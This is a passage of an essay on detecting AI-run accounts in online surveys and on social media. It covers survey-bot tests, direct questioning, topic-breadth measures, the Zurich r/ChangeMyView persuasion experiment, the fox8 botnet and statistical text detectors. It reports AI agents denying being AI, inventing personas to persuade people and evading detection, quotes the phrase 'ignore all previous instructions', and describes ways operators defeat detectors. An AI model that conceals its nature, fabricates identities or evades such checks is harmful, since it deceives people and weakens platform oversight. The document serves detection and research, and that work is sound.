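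They mainly object that Westwood does not distinguish between people who use a model to help with answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform for months without human help. He demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. Companies such as Prolific keep a long record of each participant, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys, so an agent that passes one test "must still establish a credible account history". They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his central results. This objection is reasonable, although publishing the code would also have given fraudsters a working tool.

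The agent still declined the reverse shibboleths and did too well on the capitals. But the point about account history matters for influence operations, because a fake roofer on social media has to remain the same roofer for months, and anyone can scroll back and check. Passing a single test is weak evidence that a model can do that.

Westwood has made a similar complaint about a study led by Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee among Rothschild's co-authors. The study found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood had declined to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said nobody outside the company could verify the results because Prolific had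 not made its detection tool available.

The best independent check so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 tests for AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew a human was answering. They also gave it to several AI agents and to participants on seven survey platforms. On some tests, more than 16% of the people surveyed in person failed, so a high failure rate on those tests would not be evidence of AI.

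A reverse shibboleth in several parts ranked second among the 12. It was failed by 1.4% of the people tested in person and more than 40% of the commercial agents, even though the researchers had told those agents not to reveal superhuman abilities. That implies a likelihood ratio of at least 28. By contrast, Westwood's agent had declined almost all reverse shibboleth questions, which suggests that preparing a model for the particular questions helps it avoid detection much more than a general instruction to seem human.

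The best test measured typing rather than knowledge. It flagged answers that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. It caught all the commercial agents that had only general instructions and flagged none of the people tested in person. The table shows how many respondents failed the typing test, and how many failed either that or the reverse shibboleth.

| Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed typing test or reverse shibboleth |
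|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 13.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 38.0% |

On the seven platforms, adding the knowledge question to the typing test raised the share of participants flagged by between zero and 1.9 percentage points. It raised the share by 1.4 points among people the researchers knew were human, so most of the extra online cases could be false alarms. Some may also be people who looked up the answers, which Zhang and colleagues could prevent in person but not online. A knowledge question would be more useful to someone who can't measure typing, which includes almost everyone outside the platform.

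Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, and that agent passed every test it attempted. It skipped reCAPTCHA, a check for bots, because the designer wanted to avoid breaking its terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody would use it to make money from surveys. That reasoning doesn't apply to influence operations, because a government or political client pays for the accounts and doesn't expect each answer to earn back its cost.

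### Asking outright

People who suspect an account can also just ask whether it is an AI. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study by UK government researchers, collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries. Participants read or heard the end of a conversation and gave the reply they would use to find out whether they were talking to a human.

Only 31% asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, for example whether they were married, and 11% asked them to do something that would tell a human from a machine, such as joining a video call. About 3% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI models. One participant, for example, told the other party to ignore all previous instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The largest group, 37%, did not probe explicitly. Some had misunderstood the task, while others looked for confirmation elsewhere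 or left the conversation.

The situation affected how people checked for AI more than the language or the person did. People asked directly least often in scenarios where someone was using AI to deceive, such as fake accounts on social media. They asked for demonstrations more often in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence at being called a bot.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer-service agent. The models' average rates of admitting they were AI ranged from 8% to 92%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-4o admitted it 13% of the time, and the later GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so asking again in different words may be worthwhile. Models disclosed less in the scenarios about deception, even though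 nobody had told them to conceal anything.

An operator can make an account much less likely to admit it is AI by adding a one-sentence instruction. The researchers told the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often never to say they were AI, and their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had admitted being AI nearly 90% of the time when given no role to play, dropped below 5%. Westwood found much the same in surveys. When he asked respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first digits of pi if they were a language model, his agent typed 17 every time.

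A clear admission is strong evidence that an account is run by AI, although the occasional person will admit to it as a joke. A denial is very weak evidence that a human runs the account. If AI-run accounts admit it between 3% and 27% of the time and humans almost never do, the likelihood ratio for a denial is between 0.73 and 0.97, too close to 1 to clear an account. Those figures come from the models most willing to disclose, so a denial from other models is probably even weaker evidence.

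### Why the method suits surveys better than social media

In all these studies, the other party had a reason to respond. Survey participants want to be paid, and a witness who says nothing in Turing's game will lose. An account on X or Facebook can ignore any question, and most people ignore a stranger who asks them for the capitals of the 50 states, so silence is not evidence of who runs the account. In the operation that Anthropic described in 2025, the model could already choose to ignore a post, so it could leave an awkward question unanswered even if nobody had planned for it.

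Whether an account complies with an absurd request might reveal more than whether its answer is accurate. A person who receives such a request in the middle of an argument about immigration will probably mock it or ask what it has to do with anything, while a poorly set-up model may provide the recipe or the list. This tests obedience rather than knowledge. The idea fits the success of jailbreak messages in Jones and Bergen's games, but nobody in these studies measured how real social media users respond to such requests, and some would surely play along for fun.

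People can also look things up. FLAIR allowed ten seconds to prevent this, and Zhang and colleagues had assistants in the room. On social media, a person may answer an hour later with a list copied from Wikipedia or a chatbot, and this would look normal. If one person in five did so, a test that 90% of AI-run accounts failed would have a likelihood ratio of only 4.5. The ratio would be 64 if people failed it at the 1.4% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person. An investigator could ask for something that no search would return quickly, but ordinary people would then be even less inclined to answer.

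Questioning also tests only the accounts that reply. Many accounts in influence operations just post, share or like, and operators can use software to restrict the rest to subjects that fit the persona. The accounts that answer are likely to be the talkative and carelessly built ones, so an investigator can't use their answers to estimate how many accounts in a discussion are AI-run.

The operator of a suspicious account can also read any question asked in public, and so can whoever runs the other accounts in the network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only the designer who knew the tests beat any of them, and that designer beat them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise other researchers who run surveys to vary their tests and keep developing new ones.

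The method suits forums where people expect to answer strangers' questions. Anyone on AskReddit could have tested thegentlemetre's knowledge by posting a few well-chosen questions. If an account stays on its own subjects and ignores strangers, an investigator can only examine the posts it has already made.

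## Range of topics and identities in an account's history

An account's public history shows where it has posted, how often, and what it has said about itself. An investigator can study it without questioning the account, so preparing the model for awkward questions doesn't help the operator. A program can also compare thousands of histories at once, though it compares the breadth of topics rather than knowledge.

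### Counting communities

The crudest measure of topic breadth is the number of communities an account has ever posted in. It gives one comment in a gardening forum the same weight as years of daily posting there, so researchers often prefer measures that depend on how an account's posts are distributed across communities.

Entropy is one such measure. If p_c is the share of an account's comments that it made in community c, the entropy is

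S = −Σ p_c ln p_c

summed over the communities it has used. An account that comments in only one community has an entropy of 0. The entropy grows as the comments spread over more communities, or spread more evenly. Because entropy is hard to picture, it helps to convert it to the effective number of communities,

n = e^S

which is how many equally used communities would produce the same entropy.

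Suppose two accounts have each made 100 comments in ten communities. The first made ten in each, so every share is 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, and the effective number is 10. The second made 91 in one community and one in each of the other nine. Its main community adds 0.086 to the entropy and each of the others adds 0.046, for a total of 0.50 and an effective number of about 1.65.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, can also measure how unequally an account divides its comments among all the communities on a platform, including those it has never visited. With N communities, v_i comments in community i and I comments altogether, it is

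g = (1 / 2NI) Σ_i Σ_j |v_i − v_j|

A score of 0 means the same number of comments in every community, and a score near 1 means that a few communities got nearly all of them. On a large platform this is unhelpful, because nobody can spread 100 comments evenly over 7,000 communities, so every account with 100 comments scores close to 1. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, correct for this with a normalised version. They work out g*, the lowest score the account could have reached with its number of comments, which is (N − I)/N when I is smaller than N. The normalised coefficient is then

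ĝ = (g − g*) / (1 − g*)

and an account that made every comment in a different community scores 0. The table applies all the measures to accounts with 100 comments on a platform with more than 100 communities.

| How the account spread its 100 comments | Communities | Entropy | Effective number | Normalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one community | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 91 in one, one in each of nine others | 10 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.98 |
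| Ten in each of ten | 10 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.90 |
| One in each of 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 100 | 0 |

The normalised Gini depends on how many comments an account has made. An account that divides its comments evenly among ten communities scores 0.90 after 100 comments and 0.99 after 1,000. Scores for very active accounts bunch together near 1, so the measure is only useful for comparing accounts with similar numbers of comments.

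None of these measures account for what the communities are about, so ten forums for ten football clubs count the same as ten forums on unrelated subjects.

### How widely people range

A wide range of topics and identities in an account's history is suspicious only if few people's accounts have one. The cleanest evidence of people's range comes from posts written before 2020, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write them.

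Behance is a site where designers, illustrators and photographers show their own work. Kim (2017), in *Creative Community Demystified*, collected a sample of 50,000 users and analysed the 37,777 whose gender could be inferred from their names. Users can label each project with up to three of 68 topics. A user who divided their projects equally among all 68 would have an entropy of 4.22. The average was 1.67, equivalent to an equal split among about five topics. One user whom Kim describes as a generalist had 619 projects in 48 topics, but their entropy was only 2.60, equivalent to an equal split among about 13. Six topics accounted for 71.5% of the work, and some of them, such as web design and user interface design, are closely related.

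Kim compares this with an estimate of 2.02 for Pinterest, where people collect images instead of making them. That corresponds to between seven and eight topics, although Pinterest had only 33 categories to choose from. People probably cover more topics in what they share than in what they create. If so, an account that mostly reposts will look broader than one that writes its own posts, whether a person or an AI runs it.

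Breadth on Behance also depended on how much people had posted. Kim split the users into three equal groups by number of projects. The middle group was much broader than the least active group, but the most active group was hardly broader than the middle one. A new account will therefore look narrow at first, and its range may change little after that.

Specialists and generalists coexisted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, from 2009 to 2019, according to Livan, Pappalardo and Mantegna (2021), *Quantifying the relationship between specialisation and reputation in an online platform*. The paper measures how concentrated each user's posts are with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the shares of those posts under each subject tag. The index would be 0.10 for the account above that spread its comments evenly over ten communities and 0.83 for the lopsided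 one. The distribution of scores hardly changed over the period, even though the number of tags on the site grew.

Livan and colleagues also summarise earlier research that found users on Reddit and GitHub ranging from extreme specialists to extreme generalists. Specialists were more likely to stay in their communities, and generalists were more likely to stay active on the platform. A rule that flagged accounts for breadth would therefore tend to flag long-standing human users, whom a platform least wants to accuse.

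On Stack Overflow, the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, which gives a rough measure of knowledge to compare with a user's range. Livan and colleagues studied what predicted whether a user had at least one accepted answer in a given year. Specialisation was the strongest predictor in ten of the eleven years, while answering under many different tags helped until about 2013 and hurt afterwards. Among people, then, range and successful answers tend not to go together, and an account with both might be more unusual than one with a wide range alone. The evidence is thin, because one accepted answer a year is a low bar and askers' choices depend partly on things like the order in which answers appear. All of the tags are also about programming, so answering under many of them doesn't show knowledge of unrelated fields such as law.

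Real people also tend to choose communities that go together. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2021) analysed 5.1 billion Reddit comments. The most left-wing communities hosted only 8% of political discussion, but people who commented in them made an average of 44% of their political comments there. Waller and Anderson also mapped about 10,000 communities, placing two close together if they attract the same commenters, regardless of subject. An investigator could use such a map to check whether real people choose the same combination of communities as a suspect account. A roofer who posts about roofing, pickup trucks and the local football team would look ordinary, but an account with the same entropy across three communities picked at random would look odd. Waller and Anderson built the map to study age, gender and politics,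 and did not test it on fake accounts.

### AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on its own. A human owner configures each agent, and the agent does the posting. The site works much like Reddit, with communities called submolts. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook's first six months with the six months in 2008 after Reddit first let users create their own communities. The Moltbook data contain 17.7 million comments from about 45,500 agents, and the Reddit data contain 3.1 million comments from about 50,400 people.

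The agents had a narrower range than the people. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped accounts by number of comments and compared their normalised Gini coefficients. Among accounts with few or a moderate number of comments, the agents' comments were consistently more concentrated. The gap closed among the most active accounts, where the measure leaves little room for a difference. Both groups' comments were far more concentrated than they would have been if scattered at random.

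If agents on other platforms behave in the same way, an investigator who counts communities and flags the broadest accounts will mostly flag people. However, the agents may cover more topics than their concentration scores suggest. One submolt, "general", had about ten times as much activity as the next largest. An agent that comments only there gets the most concentrated score possible, even if its comments cover many topics. Di Ciocco and colleagues excluded "general" when they studied how communities are related, but apparently not when they measured concentration. Submolts' names also matched their content less closely than subreddits' names did, and the mismatch grew over the six months.

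The study's other main result is more favourable to the hypothesis. The researchers wanted to know whether communities that share commenters are also about similar things. They did this in four steps:

- For each account, they kept only its most used communities, as many as its effective number after rounding. The lopsided account in the example above would keep two.
- They linked two communities if these shared more accounts than chance would explain, given how popular each community was and how active each account was.
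- An algorithm sorted the linked communities into clusters.
- They converted post titles into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged them for each community, and measured how similar the communities in a cluster were. A score of 1 means the same direction of meaning.

The average similarity within a cluster was 0.609 on Reddit and 0.426 on Moltbook. To estimate the scores expected if commenters ignored subject matter, the researchers shuffled the communities among the clusters, which gave averages of 0.344 and 0.347. Reddit's clusters were 0.265 above that level and Moltbook's only 0.079. People mostly moved between related communities, while agents' choice of communities was only loosely connected to subject.

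The results suggest that if an account's range of topics does reveal a model, it will be through an odd mixture of subjects rather than a large number of them. That is closer to the original idea, in which probate law, beekeeping and Hungarian grammar stand out because they are unrelated. But the similarity scores describe clusters of communities. Di Ciocco and colleagues did not score how odd each account's mixture was, so their figures can't give a likelihood ratio for any one account.

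Their comparison has other limits, some of which they point out. Reddit was a young site in 2008, with 1,913 communities in the data compared with 7,240 on Moltbook, and its early users don't represent the public of 2026 well. A recent sample of Reddit would have a different problem, because some of its accounts would be AI-run. The researchers also don't know which models the agents used, what their owners told them to do or whether they could remember earlier posts. For example, an owner may have told an agent to stay in one submolt.

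Most importantly, agents on Moltbook have no reason to hide what they are. The operator of a covert account chooses where it posts to serve a goal, and influence accounts often stick to one theme. Moltbook is evidence of how agents behave when they don't have to pass for human, so it is at best a starting point for guessing how a disguised agent would behave.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

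In the best-documented case of disguised accounts, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned summary by the researchers, describes their method. Software first discarded any post that required knowledge from 2024 or later to answer, because some of the models had no training data from that period. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the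 poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For every post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The reply went up after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. No human wrote any of the comments, but a researcher checked each one for harmful content before it appeared, so the accounts had more human review than a fully AI-run account would.

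The researchers analysed 478 replies after excluding posts that their authors had deleted. Generic replies earned deltas 16.8% of the time, personalised replies 18.0%, and replies from the specially trained model 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for ordinary users' comments. The researchers later agreed not to publish a full paper, so outsiders have had little chance to check these figures.

The accounts argued about many subjects. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) lists pit bulls, the housing crisis, diversity programmes and the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. Comments in the released data also discuss Costco's chicken, public transport, school detention and the meaning of "First Nations". Yet the community measures would classify all of these accounts as specialists. The released comments come from only five subreddits,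 and the experiment took place in one, so each account's effective number of communities must be close to 1. Thegentlemetre showed the same pattern on AskReddit. Counting communities fails to show breadth when a single forum covers every subject, and such a forum suits an operator who wants a model to talk to people about anything.

### Invented lives

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments that moderators released after the experiment came to light. The comments came from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads and make up slightly less than the full experiment. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled every comment. According to its labels, the writer adopted an identity in 42.9% of comments, for example by claiming to be an immigrant or to work in medicine, and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Only 3.9% mentioned formal credentials, such as a degree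 or a professional qualification.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because of how the researchers checked the labels. For the identity labels, they reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and saw no systematic errors. For appeals to experience, they relied on earlier studies that had tested the same labelling scheme. Their most thorough check covered a separate set of labels for cognitive biases.

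The researchers had decided in advance to let the model invent these identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison quotes a prompt the team had planned to use, which ruled out lying about facts and real events but told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". One account, markusruscht, described a Hispanic wife, her parents' arrival from El Salvador, an amnesty in 1993 and her aunts' voting habits. Willison also points out that this weakens the comparison with human persuaders, since the AI accounts may have won deltas by making up useful experiences, which honest people can't do.

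An account that invents a new identity for each argument should eventually contradict itself. The experiment's design made this likely because, in the generic treatment, the models received only the post they were answering, with no record of the identities the account had already claimed. Each of the 33 accounts also adopted an identity in about 20 comments on average, which gave it many chances for inconsistency.

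The public reports by 404 Media, Retraction Watch, Willison and The Atlantic do not show any single account claiming incompatible identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) quotes an account named flippitjiBBer that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one named genevievestrome that claimed to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a bot that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators' disclosure, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), lists similar personas, including a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled each comment separately and did not compare an account's comments with one another.

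The released data include the account that wrote each comment, so someone could answer the question by grouping by account the 657 comments that adopt an identity, listing what each one claims, and looking for claims that one person could not truthfully make together. For example, one person could be both a trauma counsellor and a survivor of abuse, but not both 24 and a grandparent.

An investigator could automate the check by adapting the experimenters' own profiling step. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces their prompt, which had a model infer a person's age band, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The investigator could split a suspicious account's history in two and profile each half. If the account belongs to a real person, the two profiles should roughly match. Nobody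 has published a test of this method. A test would need a human baseline, because people also lie about themselves online and some couples share an account.

Looking for contradictory identities would stop working once operators gave their models a memory. Software that stores each account's biography and includes it in every prompt would prevent most contradictions. The commercial operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already gave each account a fixed persona. Contradictory identities are therefore a sign of careless construction, and are likely only where a model writes each comment without such a record.

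### What Reddit caught

Neither the forum's members nor its moderators discovered the experiment. The Zurich team told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, as part of a planned disclosure. The two sides argued for more than a month over an apology and whether the team should publish, and the moderators then told the members on 26 April. Tom Bartlett, who wrote The Atlantic's report, said in NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) that without the researchers' announcement, "I don't think any of us would know".

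*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that members never raised concerns that the accounts' comments might be AI-generated. The researchers had an interest in showing that their accounts had passed as human, but other evidence fits the claim. The comments earned more than 20,000 upvotes, by the researchers' count, and Bartlett read dozens of them and thought most seemed "reasonable and genuine enough". The pace also gave readers little reason for suspicion. The team made 1,783 comments from 34 accounts in four months, or about one every two days per account, whereas thegentlemetre had posted about once a minute.

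Reddit's systems did better than its users at spotting the accounts. The researchers told members that automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the account holders. That leaves 13, the number Ho (2025) gives in the Washington Post. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes Reddit as saying it had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". But Ben Lee, the company's chief legal officer, said that Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over.

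The two statements are compatible because the filters removed 62% of the accounts one at a time, as spam, and nobody at Reddit seems to have connected them to one another or realised that models were writing the comments. 404 Media does not report what triggered the filters. It could have been anything from the accounts' age to their internet addresses, so the bans are not evidence either way on whether a wide range of subjects or identities is detectable. That range went undetected in the 13 accounts that survived, at least by people who had no reason to look.

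Most r/ChangeMyView members probably never looked at an account's history. Someone who posts an opinion there gets many replies and judges them by their arguments. The 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so hardly anyone would have met the same account twice in one discussion. A false identity would stand out only to a reader who clicked on the account's name and compared its stories.

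### Correct knowledge, account by account

Nobody appears to have measured how much correct and detailed knowledge a single account in a real campaign shows across unrelated fields, which is the sign the hypothesis depends on. The studies of Behance, Stack Overflow and Moltbook measure where accounts post. Jaidka and Ahmed measured what the Zurich accounts claimed about themselves and how they argued.

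Jaidka and Ahmed came closest to measuring knowledge when they counted appeals to outside sources such as laws, studies and reports, which appeared in 74.8% of the comments. They cite earlier research on r/ChangeMyView in which most human counter-arguments appealed to no authority, and those that did mostly appealed to personal experience. This large difference is the most promising lead in the data for testing the hypothesis. But the label records only that a comment refers to something outside the writer's experience, so a comment full of invented studies would get the same label as one full of real ones. One of the Zurich accounts wrote that Costco sells about 100 million chickens a year, and nobody checked whether that was right. The earlier research also used different threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison with human comments from the same threads is still to be done.

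To measure breadth of knowledge properly, researchers would sort each account's comments by field and extract the checkable claims. Specialists would then judge how many of the claims were correct and how many went beyond what an ordinary person knows. The researchers would have to do the same for human accounts with similar numbers of comments in the same forum, because frequent commenters on r/ChangeMyView are likely to be well-read, argumentative people who enjoy looking things up. Without that comparison, they could estimate how likely an AI account is to score high but not how likely a human account is, and the likelihood ratio requires both.

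The released comments would be a good place to start testing this sign, because researchers rarely know for certain that a model wrote everything an account posted. But they would probably overstate how well breadth identifies AI accounts. The Zurich software skipped posts that required knowledge from after 2023, so the accounts never had to argue about topics too recent for the models. This may have left a different sign, which is that the accounts commented on many subjects but not on recent news. It would also be difficult to find human accounts for comparison that certainly didn't use AI. As The Atlantic notes, the Zurich team's comparison assumed that nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. Comments from before 2020 would avoid that problem, but the topics and the users have changed since then.

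The sample is also small and uniform. One team built all the accounts with similar prompts and models, and it chose each comment for its persuasiveness. A propaganda agency that keeps its accounts to a few talking points might produce very different behavior, and the Zurich data cannot show how often such accounts would display broad knowledge.

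## Writing style as evidence

Researchers have studied the writing style of AI-run accounts much more closely than the knowledge those accounts display. Most of the work on style relies on software that scores text. The crudest sign is a statement in the post itself that a model wrote it, which readers can spot without software.

### Refusals left in posts

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, and the refusals usually use stock phrases. If an operator's software publishes whatever the model returns, the refusal appears under the persona's name. Goldstein and Lohn described thousands of accounts that posted apologies this way.

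Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model". They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts and checked 100 accounts by hand. They judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone pointed to a bot only about a quarter of the time.

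Several of the accounts that did look like bots kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, and one, fox8.news, had a name similar to that of a real broadcaster's site, fox8.com. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and called the network fox8. The accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Their recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model. Most (81.3%) were refusals to write something harmful, and another 12.3% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as looking up a particular tweet to reply to it. These shares don't show what the network usually posted, because malicious requests are more likely than harmless ones to produce refusals.

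The accounts had posted about 150 tweets each on average, so roughly one tweet in a hundred exposed them, and the rest looked ordinary. Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all the accounts as human. Yang and Menczer thought that even an expert could not have told whether AI ran the accounts by looking at them one at a time.

A refusal posted as an account's own reply is strong evidence that a model wrote it. The absence of refusals is almost no evidence that a person runs the account, since a simple keyword filter can remove them. Breadth of knowledge would not have exposed the fox8 botnet, because its accounts mostly posted about cryptocurrency.

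### What a detector measures

Once operators filter out the refusals, an investigator has only ordinary wording to go on. One approach is to measure how predictable the words are. A detector can run a post through a language model of its own and see what probability the model gives to each word. The usual measure is perplexity,

PP = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If every word had a probability of one in a hundred, it is 100. Machine text tends to score low, because the model that wrote it was choosing words that models rate as likely.

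People can write predictably too. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are now old, but low perplexity can still have more than one cause.

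Later methods try to correct for this. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a passage and checks how they affect its probability. The changes nearly always make machine text less likely, but they can make human text more or less likely. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two closely related models give to the same words. Neither method needs labelled examples.

Detectors can also count how often a text uses certain words and grammatical forms. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, had models continue 12,000 human texts and compared the results with what the people had written. According to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, one ChatGPT model used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and present participles about five times as often.

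The most accurate specialised detectors are small language models that developers train on human and machine texts, leaving the model to learn which features tell them apart. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a classifier built on a list of linguistic features, using single social media posts. The classifier with listed features had an AUC of 0.858, and the one that learned its own had 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But developers can't say exactly what a model trained this way has learned, which may include quirks of the training examples.

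General-purpose chatbots can now match these specialised tools. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested several on 36,427 documents with a simple prompt and no training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. On 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram raised no false alarms and Carbon raised one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result is at least as favourable to its competitors.

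Unlike most detectors, chatbots give reasons for their judgments, and some of these concern breadth of knowledge. They treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign that a person had supplied the ideas. But when Desai and colleagues asked which company's model had written an op-ed, two of the chatbots said that dense, accurate real-world detail was typical of Anthropic's Claude. A detector could therefore be more likely to attribute a well-informed post to a person or to a particular model, depending on the question it is asked.

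The documents in that study averaged 751 words, and most social media posts are far shorter.

### Why one post says little and fifty say more

In 2023, Yang and Menczer tried OpenAI's own detector, which scored text from 0 to 100, on individual tweets. Both "thank you" and "amen" scored over 60, higher than the average for the fox8 accounts (57.7) or for human accounts (48.6). Using the threshold that best separated those two groups, the detector labelled 815 of 1,986 random accounts (41%) as bots. When Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious, and many had posted just one or two very short tweets. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was not accurate enough.

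No detector could do much with "thank you", since people and models both write it all the time. Schnell shows how to make this exact. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a person writes the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI does. Suppose the two sources are equally common. The best possible detector picks whichever source is more likely to have produced x, so it is wrong whenever the less likely one did. Its average error is

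R = ½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ (1 − TV)

where the sum covers all possible texts. TV, the total variation distance, is ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|. It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often and 1 if they never write the same text. If TV is 0.1, even a perfect detector is wrong 45% of the time, because the missing information isn't in the text.

The same distance limits the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

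With TV at 0.1, the limit is 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues derived this bound in 2023 and argued from it that detection becomes impossible as models write more like people. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that it describes a detector with only one sample. Their example was a Twitter account, where an investigator can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the distance between n human posts and n machine posts is roughly

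TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI)

where I, the Chernoff information, is greater than zero whenever the two sources differ at all. The distance therefore approaches 1 as posts accumulate. To reach an AUC of ε when a single post has a distance of δ, the best detector needs a number of posts proportional to at least

(1/δ²) ln( 1/(1 − ε) )

For δ = 0.1 and an AUC of 0.95, this comes to about 300 posts, times a constant the theorem does not give. For δ = 0.05 it is about 1,200, so halving the difference between human and machine writing quadruples the number of posts required.

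Likelihood ratios are a simpler way to see the same effect. If a model is typically 1.2 times as likely as a person to write each post, one post is almost no evidence, but twenty independent posts have a combined ratio of about 38.

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this on real accounts. To train their classifiers, they had two open models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, replying in the same threads at about the same length. They then ran these and other detectors on the fox8 accounts and an equal number of human accounts, judging single posts first and then each account by its average score.

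| Detector | AUC, one post | AUC, whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Classifier trained on another AI-text collection | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| List of linguistic features | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| Classifier that learned its own features | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The best classifier scored about 0.97 with just 20 posts per account. Text length also helped another of the study's classifiers, which scored 0.920 on the imitated users' posts of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on those above 150.

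The account-level results probably overstate how well the method works. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the fox8 bots were easy to spot and used a 2023 model. The human tweets used for comparison were years older than the bots' tweets, so the classifiers may have partly picked up changes in how people tweet. The researchers advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

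The theory's assumption that posts are independent is also doubtful for any one account. An AI-run account's posts share a prompt, a persona and often a subject, so the twentieth post adds less evidence than the first. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also assumed that the way people write and the way the AI writes are both known. Schnell argues that people have no single way of writing, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language all write differently.

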